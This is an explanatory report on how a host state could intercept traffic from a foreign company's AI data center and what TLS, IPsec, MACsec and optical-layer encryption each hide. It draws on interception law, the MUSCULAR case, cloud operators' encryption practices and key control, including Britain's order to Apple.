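In Switzerland, carriers copy cross-border cable traffic, and a military unit searches it for terms that the intelligence service supplies. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in late 2025 that this system gives too little protection against abuse and violates the Swiss constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. Its criticisms included weak supervision and the lack of protection for journalists' sources and lawyers' communications. But the court gave the legislature five years to correct the law and allowed the surveillance to continue in the meantime.

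Governments that lose in court can still keep their connection to the cables. European judges have insisted on better approval and supervision, but a company whose activities touch national security could still be a lawful target under an improved system. In the United States, a federal court held in 2025 that searches of Section 702 data for an American's communications generally require a warrant, but that ruling does not protect companies abroad. The UAE is outside the European court's jurisdiction, and no comparable ruling there is publicly known.

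### Would a friendly host use the access?

A developer might accept all of this but argue that an allied government would not spy on a company it had invited. Hosts compete for data centers, and a state caught reading a company's traffic could lose the next project. The UAE has more to lose than most, because the later phases of its campus depend on the confidence of American companies and officials, and it imports its advanced chips from the United States under export licenses.

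Customers did punish American firms after the Snowden leaks. Huddle and Ashcroft report that Microsoft lost an email contract with the Brazilian government in 2013 and that Germany declined to renew a Verizon contract in 2014. Runbox, a Norwegian email company, gained 34 percent more customers in 2013-2014. These examples only partly support the deterrence argument. An email contract is far easier to move than a finished data center, so a host's incentive to behave well probably weakens once the developer has spent its money, unless it plans further phases. The losses also followed a leak by an insider, and a host that expects its carriers to stay silent may consider discovery unlikely.

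In Britain, Norway and the United States, officials must state a purpose, a judge is involved, and an overseer can inspect the records, so an agency could not easily use interception merely to help a local competitor. But these laws mostly protect the host's own residents. They give agencies the most freedom over traffic that crosses the border, which includes much of the valuable traffic from a foreign company's data center. A government could also have a legitimate reason to want to know what a very large computing site is doing, particularly if it regards advanced AI as a matter of national security.

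Friendly governments have reportedly used cable access to spy on each other. The Danish broadcaster DR reported in 2021 that the NSA had used a cable partnership with Denmark's military intelligence service to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway. DR had earlier reported that the NSA used the same access to look for information on European defense companies while Denmark was choosing a new fighter aircraft. DR relied on unnamed sources, and the Danish government did not confirm the details. If the reports are right, Denmark's cable access served another state's interests, and governments and companies were spied on despite their countries' friendly relations with the United States.

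The friendly-host objection therefore has some force, because a country with independent courts and a reputation to protect is probably less likely to spy on a company it invited. No public case shows a host using standing access against a foreign AI data center. But a later government could be less friendly, and the connection at the carrier would still be in place. An operator that needs its traffic to stay confidential for years would do better to assume that the host has a copy and to treat only what encryption hides as confidential.

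## Content confidentiality and what each encryption protocol hides

Operators mainly use four methods to encrypt links between sites. TLS protects a connection between two programs, IPsec protects a path between two gateways, MACsec protects the link between two neighboring Ethernet devices, and optical-layer encryption protects a whole wavelength. All four can hide the content equally well, but each leaves different addresses, names, lengths and times readable.

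### What the ciphertext has to hide

Cryptographers define content confidentiality through a game between an attacker and someone who holds the key:

1. The attacker writes two messages of equal length.
2. The key holder secretly tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two messages and gives the attacker the ciphertext.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

The attacker may also have the key holder encrypt any number of other messages along the way. Someone who guesses blindly will be right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance from that:

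advantage = |P(correct guess) − 1/2|

Encryption provides content confidentiality if an attacker with realistic computing power but no key cannot do meaningfully better than guessing at which of two equally long messages was encrypted.

An attacker's advantage is never zero, and it grows with the amount of data encrypted under one key. For TLS with AES-GCM, a very common cipher, Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, states that one set of keys can protect about 24 million full-size records, or roughly 390 gigabytes, while keeping the safety margin near 2<sup>-57</sup>, which is less than one in 10<sup>17</sup>. The two ends must change keys or close the connection before reaching this limit. The calculation assumes that AES has no weakness.

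The game favors the attacker, who writes both messages and so knows exactly what they say. If the encryption meets the definition, then even if a host state had copies of two files of the same size, the intercepted ciphertext would not help it tell which one a data center had sent.

The definition requires the two messages to have equal length because an attacker could otherwise submit one word and one whole book, then tell them apart by the size of the ciphertext. To hide length completely, the sender would have to pad every message to the length of the longest one it might ever send. The definition therefore does not cover length, nor does it cover who sent the message or when. Rescorla states that TLS does not hide the length of the data. An observer can exploit this most easily when there are few possible messages, as with a video service that has a fixed catalog, but Rescorla notes that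 lengths and timing give usable information in more complicated cases too.

Most modern protocols use authenticated encryption, which protects data against alteration as well as reading. The sender uses the key to compute a tag, usually 16 bytes, over the ciphertext and some of the readable fields. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the tags differ. Anyone can still read a header covered by the tag, but can't change it unnoticed without the key.

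To compare the four methods, suppose a server in Abu Dhabi sends a 1,000-byte message to a server at the operator's European site, and the host state copies the traffic at the landing station in Fujairah. Without encryption, the packet would be 1,040 bytes long, because the server adds a 20-byte TCP header, which contains the port numbers that identify the programs at each end, and a 20-byte IP header with the two servers' addresses. The sizes below assume AES-GCM, no optional header fields, and no padding (extra bytes that disguise the length).

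### TLS 1.3

TLS only needs the network to deliver data in the right order, so it works over any circuit, including the public internet. Encryption begins in the sending program and ends at the machine that holds the session keys. At a large site, that machine is often a front-end server that passes requests to other servers, and the operator decides whether to encrypt that traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) issued the current text of version 1.3 in July 2026 as *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (RFC Editor, 2026).

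A connection starts with a handshake. The client sends an unencrypted opening message, the ClientHello, which lists the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, contains its half of the key exchange, and normally names the destination server. The server answers with its own half. Both sides then compute the same keys and encrypt the rest of the handshake, including the server's certificate. TLS 1.2, the previous version, left the certificate readable.

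The data then travels in records of up to 16,384 bytes. Each record has a readable five-byte header with a type, a version number and a length. The type and version are the same on every encrypted record, because older network equipment expects those values, so only the length is informative. The authentication tag covers this header, the data and the real type, which is inside the ciphertext. TLS neither encrypts nor authenticates the TCP and IP headers around the record.

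In the example, TLS adds one byte for the real type and 16 for the tag, so the length field is 1,017. The observer subtracts 17 and knows that the message is exactly 1,000 bytes long. TLS allows padding, but many senders do not use it, and the Linux kernel's built-in TLS did not yet support it in March 2026, according to Mallawa (2026), in *net/tls_sw*. The observer can also read the two servers' addresses and the port, which is usually 443 for web-style traffic.

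The server name in the ClientHello is a more obvious disclosure. One internet address can serve hundreds of websites, so the client has to name the one it wants. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues call the name "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted in TLS 1.3." Their remedy, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), became an IETF specification in March 2026, according to RFC Editor's *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026). The hosting company publishes a public key, usually in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates names into addresses. The client encrypts its real ClientHello with this key and places it inside an outer one that names only the hosting company. An observer learns which company the client is contacting but not which of its sites.

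ECH works best at a company that hosts many unrelated customers. An AI operator with its own block of addresses gains less, since public registers show who holds each block. ECH would still hide a server name that reveals the server's purpose, such as "checkpoint-sync", from anyone who copied the handshake. However, the client may look up the same name in the DNS without encryption, and Rescorla and colleagues warn that the lookup would reveal it.

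Servers that know each other in advance can use a pre-shared key instead of certificates. The client sends a label for the key, and TLS 1.3 leaves that label readable unless the client uses ECH. Without ECH, an operator that labels its keys by project or site would reveal those names to anyone intercepting the traffic.

### IPsec in tunnel mode

In tunnel mode, IPsec runs between two gateways, typically routers or firewalls at the edges of the two sites. The sending gateway encrypts the whole packet, headers included, and puts the result in a new packet addressed to the other gateway. Routers on the way need only the new header, so the tunnel can cross the public internet or a carrier's private IP network as well as a dedicated circuit. IPsec does not protect traffic between the server and the gateway inside each building.

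Kent (2005), in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, specifies the packet format. The ciphertext contains the original packet, with both servers' addresses and ports, and a short trailer. The readable parts are:

- the new IP header, with the gateways' addresses and the protocol number 50, which marks the packet as ESP
- a 32-bit label that tells the receiving gateway which keys and settings to use
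- a sequence number, which goes up by one with each packet
- a starting value for the cipher, which is not secret, and the tag

The tag covers the label, the sequence number and the ciphertext. It does not cover the new IP header, parts of which routers change as they forward the packet.

The readable label can help an observer sort the traffic. If an operator sets up one tunnel for backups and another for remote administration, each has its own label, and the state can measure them separately. Gateways also commonly copy a packet's priority marking from the inner header to the outer one so routers can act on it. A state might then separate urgent traffic from bulk transfers without decrypting anything.

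In the example, the gateway pads the 1,040-byte packet slightly, because the encrypted part must end on a four-byte boundary, and sends a 1,096-byte packet. An observer who knows the usual overheads can calculate that the message was between 999 and 1,002 bytes long. The observer learns that the two sites exchanged something, but not which servers did. Kent points out that the tunnel hides the servers only if it ends at gateways and carries enough other traffic to hide the individual exchange. Queries from thousands of users would hide one another fairly well, but a single very large transfer would still stand out.

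A link can use IPsec without encrypting its content. The specification requires every implementation to support a mode that authenticates packets without encrypting them, because this mode is faster. Anyone at the landing station can read the full contents of packets sent this way.

### MACsec

MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames, the units in which neighboring network devices exchange data. Equipment makers build it into network chips, which can encrypt at the full speed of the line, so it suits high-capacity links between sites. Each device decrypts the frames it receives and encrypts them again before sending them on. Two routers at either end of a leased fiber or wavelength count as neighbors, even across an ocean, provided that nothing along the way needs to read the frames' contents.

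IEEE's *Media Access Control (MAC) Security* (2006), the first edition of the standard, also allows two customer devices to run MACsec across a carrier's Ethernet network, where switches forward frames by their hardware addresses. The carrier may deliver some frames out of order, and the receiver may then discard them as possible replays. Seaman (2026), in *MAC Data Security*, a set of slides for IEEE's working group by an engineer who helped lead the original work, adds that a carrier can insert its own fields into a frame if it removes them before the receiver checks the integrity tag. He proposes a variant for transports that do not carry the original hardware addresses. At present, an operator that leases only an IP service would have to wrap its Ethernet frames in IP packets to use MACsec across it.

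A MACsec frame begins with the readable hardware addresses of the receiving and sending ports. The first half of such an address often identifies the manufacturer. A readable security tag, or SecTAG, follows the addresses and contains some flags, a packet number and often an identifier for the sender. The rest of the original frame, including the IP packet, is encrypted. The integrity check covers all of these fields, including the addresses, because a changed address could send the frame to the wrong device.

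Encryption is optional in MACsec, as it is in IPsec, and a flag in the SecTAG shows whether the sender encrypted the frame. A state can therefore pick out unencrypted frames by reading this flag.

The packet number goes up by one with each frame, so an observer who missed part of the traffic can work out how many frames they missed. The number was originally 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion frames before the two devices need a new key. At 400 gigabits a second with ordinary 1,500-byte packets, the devices would reach that limit in just over two minutes. A 2013 amendment introduced a longer counter, according to IEEE's overview of the standard, *802.1AE*.

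IEEE's 2006 MACsec standard states that the protocol does not conceal from outsiders that a device has sent a frame, the addresses on the frame, or the number of bytes in it, and that it does not protect against traffic analysis. A later amendment can hide the end users' hardware addresses and disguise the sizes and timing of frames, as IEEE explains in a 2019 draft, but an operator has to deploy it in addition to ordinary MACsec.

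In the example, the frame is 1,090 bytes long with the longest SecTAG. The observer subtracts 50 bytes of overhead to find that the original packet was 1,040 bytes, and that the message was 1,000 bytes if the headers are the usual size. He cannot read the servers' addresses or the ports. The hardware addresses belong to the operator's edge routers, and on a leased line they add little to what is already in the carrier's records.

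### Optical-layer encryption

Optical-layer encryption happens in the equipment that puts data onto a wavelength. The International Telecommunication Union's Optical Transport Network standard defines the frames this equipment uses on long routes, but manufacturers have largely developed their own ways to encrypt them, so an operator has to ask the supplier which fields a product encrypts and whether it authenticates them. The following describes typical equipment.

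On a 100-gigabit wavelength, the transmitter sends a frame with 15,232 bytes of payload about every 1.17 microseconds, whether or not the customer has anything to send. The encryption covers the payload but leaves the overhead readable, including error counters, alarm signals and a 64-byte trace label in which engineers often name the two ends of the circuit. Many products add an authentication tag, but some only encrypt.

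Ethernet equipment fills the time between frames with a recognizable idle code, so under MACsec an observer can see exactly where each frame begins and ends. Optical-layer encryption encrypts the idle code together with the data. A 1,000-byte message takes up 80 nanoseconds of a 100-gigabit stream, and the observer sees identical-looking frames before, during and after it, so he can't tell that anyone sent a message. He can still see the wavelength's capacity and when the operator switches it on or off.

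This protection lasts only as long as the operator's ciphertext stays intact. The operator needs its own encrypting equipment at both sites and a path that leaves the payload untouched. Leased unlit fiber provides such a path on land, and some submarine cable owners lease a share of a fiber's spectrum for the sea crossing. An ordinary wavelength service also works if the carrier passes the customer's frames through whole. At the landing station, the carrier's equipment often receives the signal from land and retransmits it into the submarine cable, but it can wrap an encrypted payload in a new outer frame without decrypting it. If the carrier's own equipment does the encrypting, however, the carrier has access to the unencrypted data, and the host state may too.

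### What the observer at the landing station can read

The table shows what an interceptor can learn from the 1,000-byte message when the operator uses each method alone. The entries apply when TLS and IPsec cross a carrier's ordinary IP service, MACsec runs over a leased Ethernet circuit or wavelength, and optical-layer encryption extends from site to site.

| Field | TLS 1.3 | IPsec tunnel | MACsec | Optical-layer encryption |
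|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers' internet addresses | Readable | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Gateways' internet addresses | None in use | Readable | None in use | None in use |
| Ports | Readable | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Server name, without ECH | Readable | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Server name, with ECH | Only the hosting company's public name | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Hardware addresses | Those of the carrier's routers | Those of the carrier's routers | Those of the operator's edge equipment | Hidden |
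| Length of the message | Exactly 1,000 bytes | 999 to 1,002 bytes, with usual headers | 1,000 bytes, with usual headers | Hidden |
| Time of sending | Readable | Readable | Readable | Hidden |
| Idle gaps | Readable | Readable | Readable | Hidden |

"Hidden" means only that the field cannot be read in the copied traffic. Where the carrier's records already show whose circuit it is, IPsec and MACsec mainly conceal how the traffic divides among machines and services. They leave packet lengths and times about as visible as TLS does.

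If an inter-site link is repeatedly quiet for 50 minutes and then busy for ten, the host state can learn the schedule of whatever produces the traffic, regardless of the cipher. Optical-layer encryption is the only one of the four methods that hides these idle gaps by default, because the line always transmits at full rate, with or without encryption.

### Layers of encryption

An operator can use several encryption methods at once. In a common arrangement, two servers encrypt a message with TLS, gateways put the resulting packet into an IPsec tunnel, and optical equipment encrypts the wavelength that carries the tunnel. A 1,000-byte message becomes a 1,062-byte packet after TLS and a 1,116-byte packet after IPsec. An observer on the fiber can't pick that packet out of the constant stream of optical frames.

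An observer can read only what the outermost encryption layer leaves exposed at the point where he copies the traffic. If the optical encryption is intact there, he sees only a full wavelength. If it ends at the landing station because the operator leases a different circuit for the sea crossing, a tap past the equipment that removes it would pick up 1,116-byte packets between two gateways, with their sequence numbers and timing. If the state also got into a gateway, it would find TLS records between two named servers, but it would still need the TLS session keys to read the message.

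Extra layers therefore have two benefits. The outer ones hide metadata that the inner ones expose, though only over their own stretch of the route. Each layer also protects the content if another fails, for example because of a software flaw or a stolen key. This depends on the layers failing independently. If the same machine stores the keys for all three, or one supplier's faulty random-number generator produces them, a single break-in or flaw could defeat every layer. For the same reason, the NSA, which taps backbone cables itself, requires two independent layers of encryption in its program for protecting classified data with commercial products.

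The IEEE standard similarly recommends combining MACsec with encryption between applications, because MACsec cannot protect against the trusted network devices that handle the readable frames. TLS keeps application data encrypted through those devices but leaves exposed the headers that MACsec would hide on the cable. An operator that wants to protect both content and metadata needs at least one method that runs from server to server and another that covers the line.

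In the example, TLS and IPsec together add 76 bytes to a 1,040-byte packet, about 7 percent, and the share is smaller for full-size packets. The larger problem for high-capacity links is usually equipment, since IPsec gateways that can handle hundreds of gigabits a second are harder to obtain than switches with MACsec built in. An operator may therefore be tempted to use only MACsec on its busiest links, whose volume and timing would interest a host state most.

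### If the state alters the traffic

A state that controls a carrier can change, drop, delay or repeat packets as well as copy them. Encryption without authentication gives little protection against changes. Many ciphers combine the data, bit by bit, with a secret stream of random-looking bits, so flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. An attacker who knows a field's position and can guess its value can change it to a value of his choice without the key.

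If an IPsec tunnel encrypts traffic without authenticating it, a host state could expose the content by altering packets. The state would change the encrypted destination address inside a packet to that of a server it controls. The receiving gateway would then decrypt the packet and, unless another check stopped it, forward the readable contents to that server. Kent warns that encryption alone generally protects only against passive eavesdropping, but his specification permits it, mainly for cases where a higher layer checks integrity.

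Authenticated encryption stops this kind of attack because the altered packet no longer matches its tag. An attacker who guesses a 16-byte tag has a one in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of being right. When the tag doesn't match, TLS closes the connection, while IPsec and MACsec discard the packet and continue. The state can therefore still interrupt the traffic, but it can't change data without the receiver noticing, such as by inserting a false command into an engineer's session or corrupting a file of weights.

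A repeated packet is harder to detect because its tag is genuine. TLS counts its records and includes the count in the encryption, so a record that arrives twice or out of order fails the check. This check does not stop replay of "early data," which a client can send on a repeat connection before the handshake finishes. A state could record such data and send it again, so Rescorla requires programs to use early data only for requests that are safe to repeat. In IPsec, the receiver decides whether to check for replays, and the check works only when authentication is on. MACsec's replay protection also depends on configuration.

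Fields not covered by the authentication tag can be forged. TLS doesn't authenticate the TCP header, so a state can forge a TCP reset, a packet that causes the receiving end to drop the connection. China's censorship system has long cut connections this way. A reset must pass authentication before it can reach a connection inside an IPsec tunnel or a MACsec link. However, MACsec doesn't protect the control frames that govern the Ethernet line itself. One of these, the pause frame, signals the other end to stop transmitting briefly, so a state with equipment on the circuit might be able to slow the link by forging pause frames if the operator's equipment obeys them.

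None of the four methods can force a carrier to deliver traffic. A state can block a protocol, which is easy for IPsec because its protocol number, 50, is readable in every packet, and see whether the operator switches to something weaker. It can also delay packets and forward them unchanged. MACsec can be set to reject frames that arrive too late, typically after about two seconds, but a shorter delay passes every check. A state could delay one flow and watch which others slow down to learn which flows depend on one another.

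## Coverage, or whether every link is encrypted

The four methods protect only the links on which an operator uses them. Coverage is the share of a site's outgoing traffic that the operator encrypts before it reaches equipment the host state can touch. Such equipment includes anything the state can tap or own, and anything it can reach through an order to a company. The encryption must also last until the traffic is out of the state's reach:

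coverage = bytes that stay encrypted throughout the state's reach ÷ all bytes that leave the site

Suppose a site sends 900 terabytes a day to the operator's own routers abroad, encrypted with MACsec, and another 100 terabytes over a connection whose encryption ends at the carrier's exchange. Someone who digs up the fiber in the street can't read any of it. But the host state can order the carrier to copy that 100 terabytes inside the exchange, after it is decrypted, so coverage is 90 percent.

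The argument from encryption holds only if every link is encrypted. A coverage figure just below 100 percent can mislead, because it measures the share of bytes encrypted, not their value. An unencrypted log feed of one gigabyte a day would lower this site's coverage by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, although the logs might contain the name of every job on the site. A list of the unencrypted links is therefore more useful than the percentage.

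### MUSCULAR

Google and Yahoo had large gaps in encryption coverage in 2013, even though both paid for private fiber and guarded their buildings closely. That October, The Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying traffic between the companies' data centers in a joint project called MUSCULAR. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, relied on Snowden's documents and interviews with officials.

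Both companies kept users' data at sites around the world and copied it between those sites to prevent loss and delay. When a user contacted Google, TLS protected the connection as far as a front-end server, which decrypted the data and passed it into the private network. A hand-drawn sketch on an NSA slide marks this point with a note that encryption is "added and removed here!" The links that the agencies tapped were beyond this server and carried plaintext, which anyone with a copy can read.

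The collection worked roughly as follows:

1. The agencies copied entire data flows from the fiber at undisclosed points outside the United States.
2. GCHQ put the copy into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic.
3. NSA tools decoded the special formats that the two companies used inside their networks.
4. Filters kept what the NSA wanted and dropped the rest, such as data from the crawler that Google uses to index web pages.
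5. The selected records went to the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade.

An internal count dated January 9, 2013 listed 181,280,466 new records from the previous 30 days, or about six million a day. They ranged from metadata, such as who had emailed whom and when, to text, audio and video. The British operators let the NSA use 100,000 selectors, or about 60 records a day per selector. The Post doubted that selectors alone could account for the total. The crawler filter suggests that the agencies understood the companies' internal traffic well enough to sort it by the job that had produced it.

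The NSA could already obtain Google and Yahoo users' data through PRISM, under a process that a US court had approved. That court had no jurisdiction abroad, where the agency could presume that anyone using a foreign link was a foreigner. The Post reported that collection on this scale would have been illegal inside the United States. The NSA denied that it collected data overseas to get around the law, according to The Register's *NSA, UK hacked Yahoo! and Google data center interconnects* (2013).

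Google said it was not aware of the interception, and its chief legal officer, David Drummond, said that it did not give governments access to its systems. Yahoo said it had not given any agency access to its data centers. These denials are compatible with the leaked documents, because the fiber can be tapped without help from the company at either end.

It is less clear how the agencies reached the fiber. Barton Gellman, one of the Post's reporters, told PBS that he did not know where or how they tapped it. His evidence that they had tapped it was that they had data in formats that existed only on the companies' private networks. ITPro's *NSA intercepts data from Google and Yahoo servers* reported that access came through an unnamed telecommunications provider. Suspicion fell on Level 3, one of the seven firms that Süddeutsche Zeitung had linked to GCHQ's cable tapping. The New York Times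 found that data on Level 3's cables between the sites was unencrypted, according to La Quadrature du Net's *N.S.A. May Have Hit Internet Companies at a Weak Spot*. Level 3 neither admitted nor denied involvement, but replied that it complied with the laws of each country where it operated. Techdirt's *Was Level 3 The Weak Link* took this reply as a strong hint of its involvement.

Google had begun encrypting the links between its data centers before the Post approached it. Eric Grosse, its head of security engineering, described an "arms race" with government agencies. Yahoo had announced no such plan when the article appeared. By November 26, both companies said they were encrypting this traffic, according to SiliconANGLE's *The NSA wiretaps possibly behind Yahoo and Google surveillance* (2013).

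MUSCULAR contradicts the premise that all traffic is encrypted. The two companies involved had plenty of money and skilled engineers, but they had assumed that private fiber was secure. MUSCULAR is weaker evidence about present networks, since the large operators have changed their practice.

### What the operators say now

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have each described how they encrypt traffic inside their networks. The main accounts are Google's *Encryption in transit* (last updated in April 2025), Microsoft's *Encryption overview*, Amazon's *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls*, and *Enforcing Encryption at Scale* (2021) from Meta, then named Facebook.

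| Operator | Encryption between its sites | Default or optional | Exceptions it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | ALTS, Google's own counterpart to TLS, between services; PSP, which encrypts each connection in the network card, where the hardware supports it | Default | Connections to a virtual machine's external IP address; customers' own lines to Google |
| Microsoft | MACsec | Default | Customers' private lines to its cloud |
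| AWS | Optical-layer encryption and MACsec, with a further layer between regions | Default | Partners' networks beyond the point where AWS hands over the traffic |
| Facebook (Meta) | TLS between programs | Enforced by software on its machines | Routing messages, remote logins, approved diagnostic tools |

All four companies encrypt as a rule, so an unencrypted link between two of their sites would probably be an oversight or an exception. However, this rests on the companies' own accounts, and the certifications they cite don't establish that every link is encrypted. For example, Google's cryptographic library has passed a US government validation, but the validation doesn't cover whether every link uses the library.

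Google's encryption policy has become stricter since MUSCULAR. In 2017, Google encrypted data that left the physical boundaries it controlled but did not always encrypt data inside them, according to Dark Reading's *Google Sheds Light on Data Encryption Practices*. It now also encrypts customer data inside its networks by default. One remaining gap is traffic to certain Google-managed machines through external IP addresses, which stays on Google's network but is not automatically encrypted.

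Amazon encrypts traffic between its regions (groups of data centers in different parts of the world) before it leaves the company's secured facilities, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*. Coverage requires this order because traffic encrypted only at the landing station would already have passed through the host state's carriers in readable form.

The cloud companies' promises apply to the links they run. Microsoft does not encrypt traffic by default on ExpressRoute, its private connection between a customer's premises and its cloud. A developer that used ExpressRoute to connect its own machines in a host country would have to add encryption itself.

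Public evidence of encryption is thinnest for the links an operator might use to split a training run across data centers. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes a network that extends AI clusters across several data centers. Each pair of fibers carries 51.2 terabits a second, over 64 wavelengths of 800 gigabits a second each. The capacity between two sites is twice that of the global backbone Meta had built over ten years. The account covers the fiber, routers and optical equipment in detail but does not mention encryption.

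Meta's TLS policy may not apply to this traffic. The tool that enforces it, SSLWall, runs in each machine's operating system and blocks connections that don't use TLS. The chips in a training cluster usually exchange data by remote direct memory access, which bypasses the operating system, so SSLWall probably wouldn't detect this traffic. Meta could still encrypt the links with MACsec. Marvell, which sells chips for such links, says in *MACsec for scale-across networking* that long-distance connections like these have typically had MACsec built into the switch chip. This makes it plausible that Meta's links are encrypted but does not confirm it. If an operator used the same design abroad, any unencrypted link would carry the run's intermediate results in plaintext over the host state's fiber.

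### Where the encryption ends

A carrier can still read traffic on an encrypted link if the encryption ends on the carrier's own machine. This can happen with Google's Partner Interconnect, which joins a customer to Google through another company's network. Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview* describes MACsec on this service as running only between Google's router and the service provider's router. The provider's router decrypts the traffic, and the customer must arrange with the provider to encrypt it for the rest of the way. A customer who sees only that MACsec is switched on could easily miss that the traffic is readable inside the carrier's building, the kind of place where GCHQ and the NSA got much of their access.

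Microsoft offers MACsec on ExpressRoute only where the customer's device connects directly to Microsoft's, not on circuits that a carrier supplies, because a single party must own the key for the physical link. Microsoft and Amazon both support IPsec over carrier-supplied connections, which keeps the data encrypted as it passes through the carrier's switches. Amazon gives similar advice and recommends that customers check with their provider.

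Some carriers sell connections with encryption included, but their own devices handle the readable data. This encryption can protect the customer from thieves or from a foreign agency that taps the cable farther along, but not from the host state. The traffic therefore counts as unencrypted here unless the customer also encrypts it before it reaches the carrier.

In a rented hall, it is hard to decide where the operator's premises end. Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* says Microsoft uses MACsec when traffic leaves physical boundaries controlled by Microsoft "or on behalf of Microsoft," and an earlier Google statement used a similar phrase. A landlord that runs a building for Microsoft arguably controls it on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft's default would still cover the link to the next data center, but the wording could allow an unencrypted cable between the rented racks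 and the room where the outside fibers enter. If the landlord supplies the switches on that path, its staff can copy the traffic that crosses them. That would matter a great deal in Abu Dhabi if G42, which the national security adviser controls, ran the building's network for a foreign tenant.

The tenant can avoid this by encrypting on its own equipment. Cisco, which sells the routers, describes how customers of Equinix, a large colocation company, can run MACsec between its data centers over its network. The tenant must also check where TLS ends. If front-end servers decrypt users' requests and forward them unencrypted over the landlord's switches to racks elsewhere in the hall, the tenant has the same gap in encryption that Google had, on a smaller scale.

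Encryption can also end without the operator intending it. Some routers have a setting that lets traffic continue unencrypted when the two ends cannot agree on MACsec keys. A host state that controlled the circuit could then force the link into plaintext by blocking the key exchange. Amazon's Interconnect service transmits customer traffic only while the encryption session is active, and an ExpressRoute connection with mismatched MACsec keys stops. The operator will notice an outage, but a silent switch to plaintext could last for months.

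### Management and monitoring traffic

Engineers need some connections to work even when other systems fail, so they often exempt them from encryption rules. SSLWall allows exemptions for SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, for BGP, which routers use to announce the addresses they can reach, and for approved diagnostic tools. The SSH exemption exposes little, since SSH encrypts its own traffic. But BGP sessions are usually readable unless a lower layer encrypts them. A host state that copied them could learn which address blocks belong to a site and when engineers add or reroute capacity. Link encryption prevents this by encrypting BGP along with everything else, as MACsec does when a customer enables it on a direct ExpressRoute connection.

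Network-monitoring reports could disclose even more. Routers and switches regularly report faults and the amount of data on each port to a central system, and older versions of SNMP, a widely used monitoring protocol, send these reports unencrypted. Optical-layer encryption on the main link hides its idle gaps from a tap, but if the router reported that link's load unencrypted over an ordinary internet connection, the host state could read the figures.

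Such reports may leave by a route that the network team doesn't consider part of the inter-site network. Operators often keep a separate connection from a local carrier to reach their routers when the main links are down. Suppliers of power and cooling equipment may also monitor their machines remotely, and the data they collect could track the site's electrical load. These connections carry so little traffic that a search for the busiest links would miss them.

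Large operators admit they have trouble finding every unencrypted connection. AWS acknowledges that network administrators "often cannot tell" whether their traffic is encrypted. Its checking tool can report or block unencrypted traffic, but for connections to Amazon's own services it relies on the port number and the service's settings rather than inspecting packets. Meta (2026) supplements its automated inventory with reports from developers because monitoring can't catch every case. An earlier enforcement project at Facebook found torrent clients, message queues and some Java applications without TLS, and engineers built a proxy to encrypt these programs' connections.

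An operator can test coverage more directly by putting a splitter on its own outgoing fiber, sending a file with known text over every kind of connection, including the backup and monitoring ones, and searching the copied traffic for that text. This is more reliable than checking whether the copied bytes look random, because compressed files look random too. The test detects only what is readable at that point on the fiber. To learn whether a carrier decrypts the traffic farther along, the operator would need the carrier's cooperation or a second splitter on the far side of the carrier's network.

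## Control of the keys

A host state that obtains the right key can read everything it has copied from an encrypted link. Long-term keys identify a server or router and stay in use for months or years. Session keys encrypt the traffic, and the two ends replace them often. An operator can store some long-term keys abroad, but a session key must be in the memory of the machines that use it, one of which is in the host country. A foreign data center's keys are therefore never completely out of the host state's reach, but protection can still be adequate if the keys are difficult to obtain and each one decrypts only a little traffic.

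### How two machines agree on a key

Most encrypted connections begin with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two machines agree on a secret over a line that others can read. In the original version, both use the same large prime number *p* and a small number *g*, neither of which is secret:

1. A server in Abu Dhabi picks a random secret number *a* and sends g<sup>a</sup> mod p, the remainder after dividing g<sup>a</sup> by p.
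2. A server in Europe picks its own secret *b* and sends g<sup>b</sup> mod p.
3. Each server raises the number it received to the power of its own secret. Both arrive at g<sup>ab</sup> mod p and derive the session keys from it.

An eavesdropper sees p, g and the two remainders. To compute the shared value, he would have to work back from g<sup>a</sup> mod p to a, which is known as the discrete logarithm problem. Newer systems do the same with points on an elliptic curve, which gives equal security with much shorter numbers. Each server uses the long-term keys only to check that it is talking to the right partner.

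If both servers delete a and b afterwards, the session has forward secrecy, so someone who later steals a long-term key still can't read the session.

### An order to the operator

Many states can punish a refusal to decrypt, with maximum sentences of five years in Britain for national security cases and seven years in India. These laws work best against a company that already has the key. Britain's notice to Apple went further by covering data that Apple could not read.

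Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional feature that encrypts most of a user's iCloud storage with keys that only the user's devices hold. In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the means of carrying out warrants. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice covered users worldwide and included data under Advanced Data Protection. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain rather than comply. That left British customers with standard iCloud storage, where Apple holds the keys to most of the data, so the government can obtain that data with a warrant and without a backdoor.

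The American government objected to the worldwide scope. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times later reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, which Computer Weekly describes as limited to British users. In October the Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

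On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The Home Secretary had argued that even confirming this would harm national security, but she produced no assessment that the tribunal's earlier disclosures had done any damage, as Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that Britain cannot order interception abroad and that the law does not let ministers dictate a company's security features, according to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*.

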